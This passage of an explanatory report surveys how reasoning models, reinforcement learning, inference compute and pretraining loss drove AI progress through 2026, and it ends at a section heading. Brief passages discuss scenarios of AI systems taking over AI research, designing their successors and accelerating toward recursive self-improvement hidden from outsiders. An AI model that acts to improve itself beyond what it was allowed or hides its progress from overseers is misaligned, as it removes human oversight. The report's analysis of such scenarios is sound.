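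In that pattern, more spending on training brings smoothly better results. For example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Meanwhile, new ideas and better chips make each level cheaper to reach, and Amodei guessed that the cost falls about fourfold a year. Companies put the savings into better models, so their total spending keeps rising. They also occasionally change what they scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining, and in 2024 they added RL for chains of thought.

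On this account, R1 was cheap because developers were still spending very little on the new stage. At that level, going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and any company with a strong pretrained model could afford that. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies raised RL spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

He was more impressed by DeepSeek-V3, the model to which DeepSeek had added reasoning, but thought its low cost was also roughly on trend. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind American models from a year earlier, and costs had been falling about fourfold a year, so a training cost one-eighth of theirs would have been normal. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would still take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If he is right, the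 entry-cost premise still holds, and controls on chips matter more than before.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in giving pretraining the central place. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that the many methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data (Pachocki, 2026). He treats prediction and compression as equivalent, since a program that predicts text well can store it in less space by giving short codes to likely text. He therefore proposes tracking progress by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) divides the work similarly, with pretraining giving a model knowledge, post-training letting it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software letting it apply the knowledge to tasks.

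OpenAI's figures partly support this view. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But the same figures show little improvement in the earlier period. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

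Amodei and Pachocki also differ on what RL does. Amodei describes it as a second thing to scale, with its own returns to spending. Pachocki's wording suggests that RL mainly harnesses what pretraining has produced. If so, those returns should shrink unless base models also improve.

### A large gain that cannot be repeated

Reasoning models started from almost no thinking time, so increasing it to a minute was a huge proportional jump that developers could still afford. A few more jumps of that size would use up the world's chips. Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, describes the returns to inference compute as roughly logarithmic, which makes this limit more serious because each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the compute again.

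Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued that spending more on RL, which is a one-time cost, would not be an effective way for developers to avoid the problem, because most of RL's gains had come from letting models make good use of longer chains of thought. RL also improved answers of a fixed length, but not enough to drive progress. With pretraining also stalled, he expected slower progress and longer timelines, with more of the remaining gains coming from inference. His *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* supports the argument with measurements on several benchmarks.

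In January 2026, Rob Wiblin presented the case to a wider audience on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers risks from AI. He said that more than two-thirds of reasoning models' improvement came from longer thinking, and that giving models 10 or 100 minutes to answer ordinary questions would take more chips than exist.

Wiblin also explained why RL uses so much compute. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token of text that people have already written. In RL, it has to write its own attempts, most of which fail, and after hundreds of pages of reasoning it may learn only whether the final answer was right, not which step went wrong. Ord had estimated that RL might be only one-millionth as compute-efficient as pretraining. Through 2025, training on mathematics and code also mostly didn't carry over to messier tasks such as booking a flight or organising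 an event, though many people in the industry had hoped it would.

Between early 2025 and early 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus accordingly moved their expected date for strong AGI from July 2031 to November 2033. But Wiblin was not confident in his explanation. Companies had scaled pretraining until the returns fell, then RL from human feedback, then reasoning. If they keep finding something else to scale, a series of one-off gains will look like steady progress.

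The update that 80,000 Hours added in February 2026 weakens the argument further. New models from Anthropic and OpenAI had made large advances in coding and long tasks, and many experts had shortened their timelines again. The update also reports three technical objections:

- Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, something that costs 100 times too much today becomes affordable in two to three years.
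- The figure of one-millionth rested on thin data from early models such as o1 and o3, and RL methods had probably improved since.
- Several researchers argued that RL raises the limit of what a model can do at all. Older models almost never completed software tasks that take a person much more than ten minutes, however long they thought, while newer ones often manage tasks of several hours.

Wiblin still didn't think companies had found a new input to scale. He attributed the advances to many small improvements in data, algorithms and the allocation of compute.

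Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to how Ord counts gains from inference scaling. People also take longer over larger tasks, so a rising cost per task doesn't show that AI is becoming less competitive. Suppose one model does a $100 job for $5 and its successor does a $1,000 job for $50. The successor uses ten times as much compute but still costs 5% of what a person would be paid, and further progress of this kind would never price it out of the market. The essay counts a gain as inference scaling only if the cost rises as a fraction of the human cost, and its author suspects that most of the gains in 2025 don't meet that definition.

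After these objections, the view supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that developers can't quickly multiply thinking time for everyday questions by the same factor again. It doesn't follow that AI progress as a whole must slow down.

### The start of a loop

In the second half of his February paper, Ord considers what happens if developers spend the extra inference inside the lab. The simplest use is to make training data. A reasoning model can write large numbers of proofs and programs, and the developer can check them and add the best to the next pretraining run's data. In fields without clear answers, the developer could have a model draft many essays, edit them over several rounds and keep only the best. A reasoning model could also pick out the better documents from human-written text. The web still held about 30 times as much text as a GPT-4-level model trains on, which suggested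 to Ord that developers were limited more by the quality of text than by the amount.

If that were all, he thought, pretraining would resume and the older picture would largely return. But a developer could also train a new model to achieve quickly what the old one achieves only by thinking at length, and then repeat the process, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Each round might take much less time than the gap between major pretraining runs. The finished model would be more capable without needing extra compute for each answer, so the copies premise would still hold.

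Much of this progress could happen out of public sight. The EU's rules count the compute used in this process, but they require oversight only when a company puts the model on the market. Until then, outsiders couldn't tell how good the best models were or whether progress was speeding up. Voters and lawmakers who hadn't tried the models would have little reason to change their views, and the release would come as a greater shock. Ord therefore wanted companies to disclose what their current models can do and what they plan next. He was unsure that the loop would work, since it might level off early, need ever larger models or succeed only in fields such as mathematics and coding.

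*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a different loop, in which AI systems take over AI research and design their own successors. This loop depends on research labour, whereas Ord's depends on training data, though a lab could have both. According to 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027* has a superhuman coder arriving about a year and a half earlier than its authors expected. Critics replied that AI research involves much more than coding, and that improvements get harder to find, so a lab may need more and more AI help just to maintain its pace. The first model behind the scenario left out this growing difficulty, and including it delayed the forecast by one to two years.

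Two of them returned to the subject in December 2026, in response to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such limits but doubt that they would be enough. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build smarter systems despite the cap.

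### Where the views agree and conflict

The claim that the old premises break and the claim that a loop has started are two branches of the same argument. The first is about inference at deployment, and the second is about inference during training. Developers do both, so how much they do of each matters more than which claim is correct in principle.

Amodei's position also allows for a one-off gain. His crossover point is a short period of cheap, rapid improvement that ends when spending catches up. He disagrees with Wiblin about what comes next. Amodei expects larger RL budgets to keep producing gains, while Wiblin doubted that the world had enough chips for another thousandfold increase.

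Ord supports both the view that the gain is one-off and the view that the premises are broken, but the two are in more tension than his support might suggest. If thinking time rose a hundredfold and then stopped, forecasters could divide their estimates of the number of copies by 100 and otherwise forecast much as before. The premises fail more thoroughly if thinking time keeps growing. In his later essays, Ord expects inference to supply much of the remaining progress, but in Wiblin's version, thinking time reaches a limit.

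The views conflict most directly over base models. If other methods mainly harness the results of pretraining, a limit on pretraining loss should limit those methods too. But a developer could stop improving base models today and still build a superhuman researcher if Larsen and colleagues are right.

The table sets out what each view predicts. Entries in italics follow from a view's argument, although its holders did not state them.

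| Question | Old premises break | Same scaling, new ingredient | One-off gain | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the gains come from, and will they last? | From longer thinking at deployment, for as long as developers can get past the plateaus | From more compute in whichever stage rewards it, for as long as budgets grow | Mostly from the first large increase in thinking time, with slower progress afterwards | From training on the output of reasoning models, or from automated research, with progress speeding up |
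| What is happening to pretraining? | It has stalled or slowed | It is still the foundation and still improving | It has stalled or brings smaller returns | It revives with better data, or existing base models are already enough |
| Do training-compute thresholds still work? | They miss models that gain ability from heavy inference | *They still pick out the leading models if they count RL* | *They need one adjustment and then work as before* | They count the compute, but oversight may begin only at release |
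| What happens to costs? | Each use becomes more expensive, and early human-level systems may cost more than people | A given ability gets cheaper, while spending on the best models rises | The cost of thinking limits further gains at the frontier | Most of the cost comes before release, and the finished model is cheap to run |
| How fast do abilities spread? | Smaller firms may enter, but weights are worth less without chips | Many companies catch up briefly, then those with the most chips pull ahead | *Followers catch up as the leaders slow down* | *The leaders pull ahead inside their labs, by a margin outsiders can't measure* |
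| Can forecasters see changes coming? | Less well than when pretraining drove progress | They can extrapolate the overall trend, *but not the next ingredient* | They can foresee the limits set by chip supply, but not the next technique | Not from outside, unless companies disclose what their models can do |

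## How much progress came from reasoning, and whether it can be repeated

The four views differ partly on things researchers can measure: how much reasoning improved models' abilities, whether reinforcement learning (RL) or longer thinking produced the gain, and whether developers can get more of it. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for RL or which base model a product is built on, so outsiders have had to rely mainly on test scores.

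### The size of the first gain

In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI asked how many times more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a factor they call the compute-equivalent gain. To estimate it, they took a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute used to train the non-reasoning model.

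On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1 scored about as well as the curve predicts for a GPT-4o with nine times as much pretraining compute. Ho and Berg repeated the exercise on MATH level 5, a set of problems from high-school competitions, and on a mock version of AIME. Their estimates of the equivalent increase in pretraining compute ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more compute to train than the ordinary ones. If pretraining compute was growing fivefold a year, a tenfold increase would have taken about 17 months.

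They could fit a curve for only one other family, Anthropic's Claude. They had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Anthropic had described 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking turned off, as an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't confirm it. The gain was again about 10. Because users can turn the thinking off, Ho and Berg could also roughly separate the improvement with thinking off from the further improvement with thinking on. The two were about equal, so each contributed a factor of about 3.

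Ho and Berg describe the estimates as highly uncertain. They had few models to work with, and some may have been trained on test questions. Their curves also ignore improvements in pretraining methods, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small. The gain also depends on the test. With a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the wider set of benchmarks that Epoch AI runs showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. For example, reasoning models were barely better at guessing where a photo was taken or at writing fiction.

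### How much of it came from longer thinking

In October 2025 Ord reanalysed the same data and attributed much less of the gain to RL. Even with thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes at least twice as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it does some reasoning in the answer itself. The half of the gain that Ho and Berg attributed to reasoning training therefore comes partly from longer thinking.

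To separate the two, Ord plotted each score against the number of tokens the model wrote, on a logarithmic axis. On MATH level 5, the points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at different thinking budgets lie close to a straight line, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's point lies slightly below it. The gap at the length of 3.5 Sonnet's answers is 6 percentage points, which is the gain from RL with length held constant. Moving along the line to chains of thought about 30 times as long adds another 28 points, so longer thinking accounts for 82% of the 34-point gain.

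| Benchmark | Gain from RL at the same length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The MATH figures also explain much of the disagreement with Ho and Berg. Using 30 times as many tokens adds 28 points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the length of the answer adds about as much as the 6 points from RL. With thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet writes about twice as much as 3.5 Sonnet, which should add nearly 6 points to the gain from RL. Ignoring length would therefore make the gain from RL on this test look like about 12 points instead of 6.

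Ord used only one pair of models and made the same assumption about their relationship. If Anthropic had also improved the base model, RL's true share would be even smaller. The mock AIME result is less reliable than the others because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the line must bend near the ends. Ord also tried S-shaped curves and still found that longer thinking contributed much more.

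The split is better suited to predicting costs than to explaining the gain. A model without RL for reasoning makes poor use of extra tokens, as GPT-4o's small gain from voting showed. The 28-point gain on MATH required both the training and the tokens, but Ord assigns it to the tokens because they add to the cost of every answer. Without the RL, letting the old model write 30 times as much would have gained far less than 28 points.

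Both models answered the same questions, so Redwood Research's objection that larger tasks naturally use more compute doesn't apply here. The objection matters more for measurements in which the tasks get longer.

### Progress since the first reasoning models

A tenfold gain could have been a single step, after which progress returned to its old pace. Epoch AI tested this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) with four measures. The first, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The others were an index of mathematics tests, a measure of the length of tasks models can complete, and an index based on a coding test called WeirdML.

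The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve.

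The best score on Epoch AI's ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Most of the gain came after the first reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released alongside o1-preview, scored 136.6, about 6.6 points above the previous leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, another 26 points higher.

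DeepSeek's V3 and R1 provide a check on the first step because they share a base model. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, again a difference of 6.6 points. This probably understates the full effect, since DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model.

WeirdML is a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. A single straight line fitted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. This may be because each model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and because developers haven't concentrated their RL on tasks of this kind. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in the trend could easily go undetected.

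The measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and companies have focused their training. Epoch AI warns that abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly. The timing also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because developers began using more RL, longer outputs and more inference compute within a few months of each other. The record of leading models without reasoning ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so any other improvements companies made after that also make the trend line for reasoning models steeper.

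By 2026 there were at least two likely causes of progress besides reasoning. OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster, as Cotra and Denain measured, and AI systems were doing more of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up. Reasoning made that research possible, so it contributed to the speed-up indirectly.

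### Longer and longer tasks

METR measures progress by time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of its attempts at tasks that take such a person an hour, though the model itself may be much faster or slower.

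In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (August 2025) put the historical doubling time for models' time horizons at about 210 days, with 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. He had thought that large increases in RL might produce a sudden jump to eight-hour horizons by then, but that had not happened. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at a doubling time of 210 days.

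The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizon estimated for any single model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The older task set had few very long tasks left that could separate strong models, and for many of these METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty about the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check could not rule out that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

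A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may account for some of the rapid growth around the arrival of reasoning models. It can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the leading models' horizons were already longer than 30 minutes by then.

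As with the ECI, the time-horizon trend comes mainly from work that is easy to check. METR's November tests also included research tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend is therefore stronger evidence for scenarios that depend on AI writing and testing code than for those that depend on AI choosing what to research.

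### Gains without better pretraining

Comparing pretraining loss is a more direct way to separate the effect of reasoning from improvements in the base model. If two models predict unseen text equally well but one scores much higher on benchmarks, most of the difference should come from what developers did after pretraining and from how long each model reasons before answering.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had similar pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively for capability. Epoch AI's own table has a slightly narrower gap, with ECI scores of 128.8 and 147.1. Even the narrower gap represents about three years of progress at 6 points a year, the old pace for models without reasoning.

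Reasoning may not account for the whole gain from GPT-4o to o3. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released two days before o3, doesn't use extended reasoning and scored 137.5. Ho and Berg thought that OpenAI might have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. If so, about half the gain could reflect other improvements to OpenAI's training. The remaining 9.5 points are closer to the difference between DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

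Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, extended this kind of comparison to 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured how well each base model predicted text written after its training data ended, and fitted the equation

ECI = a + b × base model's loss + c × release date.

The coefficient c, the improvement over time among models with equally good bases, was 6.9 ECI points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so models with the same loss improved 52% as fast as the frontier (interval 35% to 75%). The results were similar whether the test text was code, web pages or a miscellaneous mixture.

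All 19 models were already reasoning models, so the 6.9 points a year don't include the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning one. Post-training and longer thinking kept producing gains after that step, contrary to a strict version of the one-off view. But about half the progress was associated with better base models, which fits the view that pretraining remains the foundation.

Ivanov doubts that the percentage applies to the leading closed models. It might also change if companies agreed to limit pretraining loss, because they would then put more effort into everything else. If the percentage did hold, such a limit could at most halve the pace of progress.

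### How much more RL can buy

The argument that RL will soon stop yielding worthwhile gains comes mostly from Ord, who based it on the two o1 charts. Over about a hundredfold increase in compute, longer thinking raised accuracy on AIME from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. By this estimate, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking would take 10,000 times as much RL.

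Ord checked the rule against later models. OpenAI's published training curve for o1 and o3 shows accuracy on AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL training. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL training for o3 as for o1, and o3 could match o1 with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on two benchmarks. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL training, but OpenAI had not said how much it used.

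One likely reason for the low returns is that a model learns very little from each long attempt. Ord makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) and estimates that RL provides less than one ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Scaling up RL was still good value at first because companies had spent so little on it. Suppose RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. Multiplying it by ten raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining run, an increase of about 9%. If the model can then reach the same scores with a third of the tokens, the developer saves far more in deployment than it spent on the extra training. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining run, so training costs 5.5 times as much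 for the same saving in tokens.

Ord also compared RL with the leaps between GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. He estimated that an equivalent leap would take a million times as much RL compute, because each tenfold increase in inference compute improves ability less than the same increase in pretraining, and RL improves it less still. Companies had already scaled up RL by about that much, but from a tiny base. Doing so again from the level of Grok 4 would take five data centres for each chip in the original data centre, and five years of the world's electricity. In October 2025 he expected one more jump in ability from ten times as much RL. By November, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* allowed for "another jump or two" from increases of 10 or 100 times.

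Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that more thinking is often a better use of compute than more RL when a model can already solve a task. But it objects that Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord's November version partly answers this by using a later OpenAI chart that labels the relative amounts of compute. There are still few points, and they come from one company and mostly one contest.

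Epoch AI's other objection, that a better algorithm can change the slope, is harder to answer. The reply cites experiments in which a newer RL method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. Doubling the slope would remove the whole difference Ord found between RL and inference. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show that OpenAI or anyone else achieved this at full scale. But OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost, and has had more reason since.

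Published scaling studies can't settle the matter because they are so much smaller than commercial training runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs could supply in about two hours. The study fitted S-shaped curves to RL results so that developers could predict the outcome of a long run from its early part. In the middle of such a curve, accuracy rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, as in the o1 chart. Near the top, the curve flattens, and more RL on the same kind of problem improves accuracy only slightly.

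A company can start a new curve by training on new kinds of task or with a better base model. Epoch AI reports that much of the effort after o1 and o3 went into areas beyond mathematics and code. This could explain why progress continued even if Ord was right about the returns on any one set of problems. Between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and June 2026, the best ECI score rose by 12.5 points, or about 15 points a year, the same pace as between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5. Companies haven't published enough about their RL spending to show whether this gain took less compute than Ord's rule implies or came from something other than RL.

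### Whether RL creates new abilities

RL might raise the limit of what a model can do, or it might only make the model more likely to produce answers that its base model could already produce occasionally. In the second case, no amount of RL would take the model beyond what its base could do. Pachocki's remark that other methods mostly harness what pretraining has produced suggests the second possibility.

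In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted the problems each solved at least once. The trained versions did better with a single attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems.

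A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems. RL raises its chance on the first problem to 50% but lowers its chance on the second to zero, because training has narrowed the range of approaches the model tries. With one attempt at each, the trained model solves 0.5 problems on average and the base model 0.02. With 256 attempts at each, the base model has about a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model almost certainly solves the first and never solves the second.

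The way RL works makes a ceiling plausible. In R1's training, the model learned nothing from a question when all 16 of its attempts failed, so RL can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes finds. But the set of problems it sometimes solves can grow during training. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved problems on which the starting model failed every time. The starting model had already learned from R1's outputs, so the result shows that RL can extend the abilities of a reasoning model, but not necessarily those of an ordinary base model.

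Epoch AI takes the same side on practical grounds, holding that RL has let models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking, including many in METR's set. Long tasks make the two positions harder to tell apart. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 37% of the time. With 400 steps, the less reliable model would succeed about once in 800 million attempts and the more reliable one about once in 56. So even if RL added no new skill at any step, users could see a model complete tasks that had seemed impossible.

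The dispute therefore matters most for forecasts of progress on short, hard problems whose solution depends on a single idea that the base model never produces. On long tasks made of familiar steps, models can keep improving for some time by becoming more reliable, even if the kind of ceiling that Yue and colleagues measured doesn't rise.

### When longer thinking makes answers worse

Longer reasoning costs more, and on some tasks it can also make models less accurate. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks that show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant probabilities or code, and has to say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distractions were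 mathematical and to about 80% when they were code.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning either by asking for a particular amount or by letting each model answer five times and ranking its answers by length. With five mathematical distractions, R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it didn't fall when the researchers asked for a particular amount of reasoning. This suggests that length wasn't always the cause, since a confused model may also write more. Claude Opus 4 got worse with both methods, which is stronger evidence that the extra reasoning reduced accuracy.

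Models made different errors on other tasks. When they predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, longer reasoning led them from sensible assumptions to plausible but irrelevant details. All the models had trouble staying on track in logic puzzles with many clues. But when the researchers controlled the length of reasoning, OpenAI's o3 did better with more of it on the fruit question with distracting code.

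Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures and didn't find the same decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their results are therefore compatible with the usual gains from more inference compute, but developers can't expect a larger thinking budget to improve every answer. Some of the failures look fixable, since a few worked examples largely corrected the models' mistakes in predicting grades.

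## Whether pretraining stalled, and its acceleration in 2026

Ord's forecast of slower progress depended on the returns to RL and on his belief, which many others shared through 2025, that larger pretraining runs had stopped bringing much improvement. Measurements that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show that both companies' base models are now clearly improving. OpenAI's figures also show a long flat stretch before that, so the people who spoke of a stall had noticed something real, though they disagreed, often without saying so, about what it was.

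### The slowdown reports and GPT-4.5

The belief that pretraining had stalled spread through news reports in November 2024. Ord cites a 9 November article in The Information, "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows", and a 20 November TechCrunch article on diminishing returns. By January, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall". This worried him because the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were all due to pass or revise AI laws that year, and most of the drafts assumed that larger pretraining runs led to more advanced AI.

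GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest pretrained model, seemed to confirm the reports. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the model's developers thought of pretraining as compression. They preferred to track how well the model predicted text, rather than its benchmark scores, because small gains in prediction can produce large changes in behaviour. Most users noticed no such change. The researcher Nathan Lambert titled his review "GPT-4.5: 'Not a Frontier Model'?", and Ord cites the review as evidence that building models much larger than GPT-4 brought only modest practical gains.

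GPT-4.5 looked worse because of when it was released. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it scores 137, ten points above GPT-4o. But o1, which OpenAI had released months earlier on what appears to be a smaller base model, scores 142.5. Later in 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, making it the first main GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Epoch AI attributed the decrease to the high returns on post-training at the time and expected GPT-6 to reverse it.

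### What people meant by a stall

"Pretraining has stalled" can mean that companies stopped making their training runs larger, that larger runs brought smaller gains than before, or that companies found a better use for additional chips. These claims are easy to confuse because any of them would lead a company to release models built on similar base models for a couple of years, but they imply very different forecasts. If returns have collapsed, spending more on pretraining won't help, whereas if companies have merely found a better use for their chips, they will return to larger runs once that use becomes less rewarding.

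Training runs grew more slowly in 2025, as far as outsiders can tell. Ord contrasts the fivefold annual growth from 2020 to 2024 with a lower rate in 2025 that he couldn't quantify. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 fits this.

The evidence for falling returns is weaker. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o, and it gained ten points in nine months, faster than the roughly six points a year that models without reasoning were gaining. Whether returns fell depends on how much compute OpenAI used, which the company hasn't published. Ord thought the scaling laws that relate compute to prediction might still hold, but that companies could no longer exploit them by quickly building larger runs, perhaps because they lacked good text.

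The claim about the next chip has much better support. OpenAI gained 15.5 points by building o1 on GPT-4o's level of pretraining, and Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning training added less than 20% to the compute of an ordinary model. A company with that option would postpone a very large pretraining run even if the run would have worked exactly as the scaling laws predict.

### How OpenAI measured its base models

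On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The number is simple to calculate. Raschka uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model reads the first three words, and the researcher looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in a long text gives

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

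where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it gave the correct token a probability of 37% on average (a geometric mean, since the formula averages logarithms). GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, or 47%, and an unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732, or 48%. Compressing 1,000 tokens of the test text takes about 1,310 bits with GPT-4's predictions and 1,100 with GPT-6.2 Astra's.

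The test text is a fixed set of code that OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before then the loss fell by 0.022 a year, and afterwards by 0.156 a year. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about eleven months at the later one. The ratio between the two rates is uncertain, and METR gives a range of 4 to 10.

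A break toward faster progress is surprising because the usual scaling laws predict that progress slows when compute grows at a steady rate. In these laws, part of the loss comes from unpredictability in the text itself, and the rest shrinks by a constant fraction each time compute grows tenfold. If the removable part is 0.40 and each tenfold increase removes a quarter of what remains, the first increase lowers the loss by 0.10, the next by 0.075 and the one after by 0.056. A sevenfold acceleration means that compute grew or methods improved much faster than before, or that something is odd about the measurement.

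### What could have caused the break

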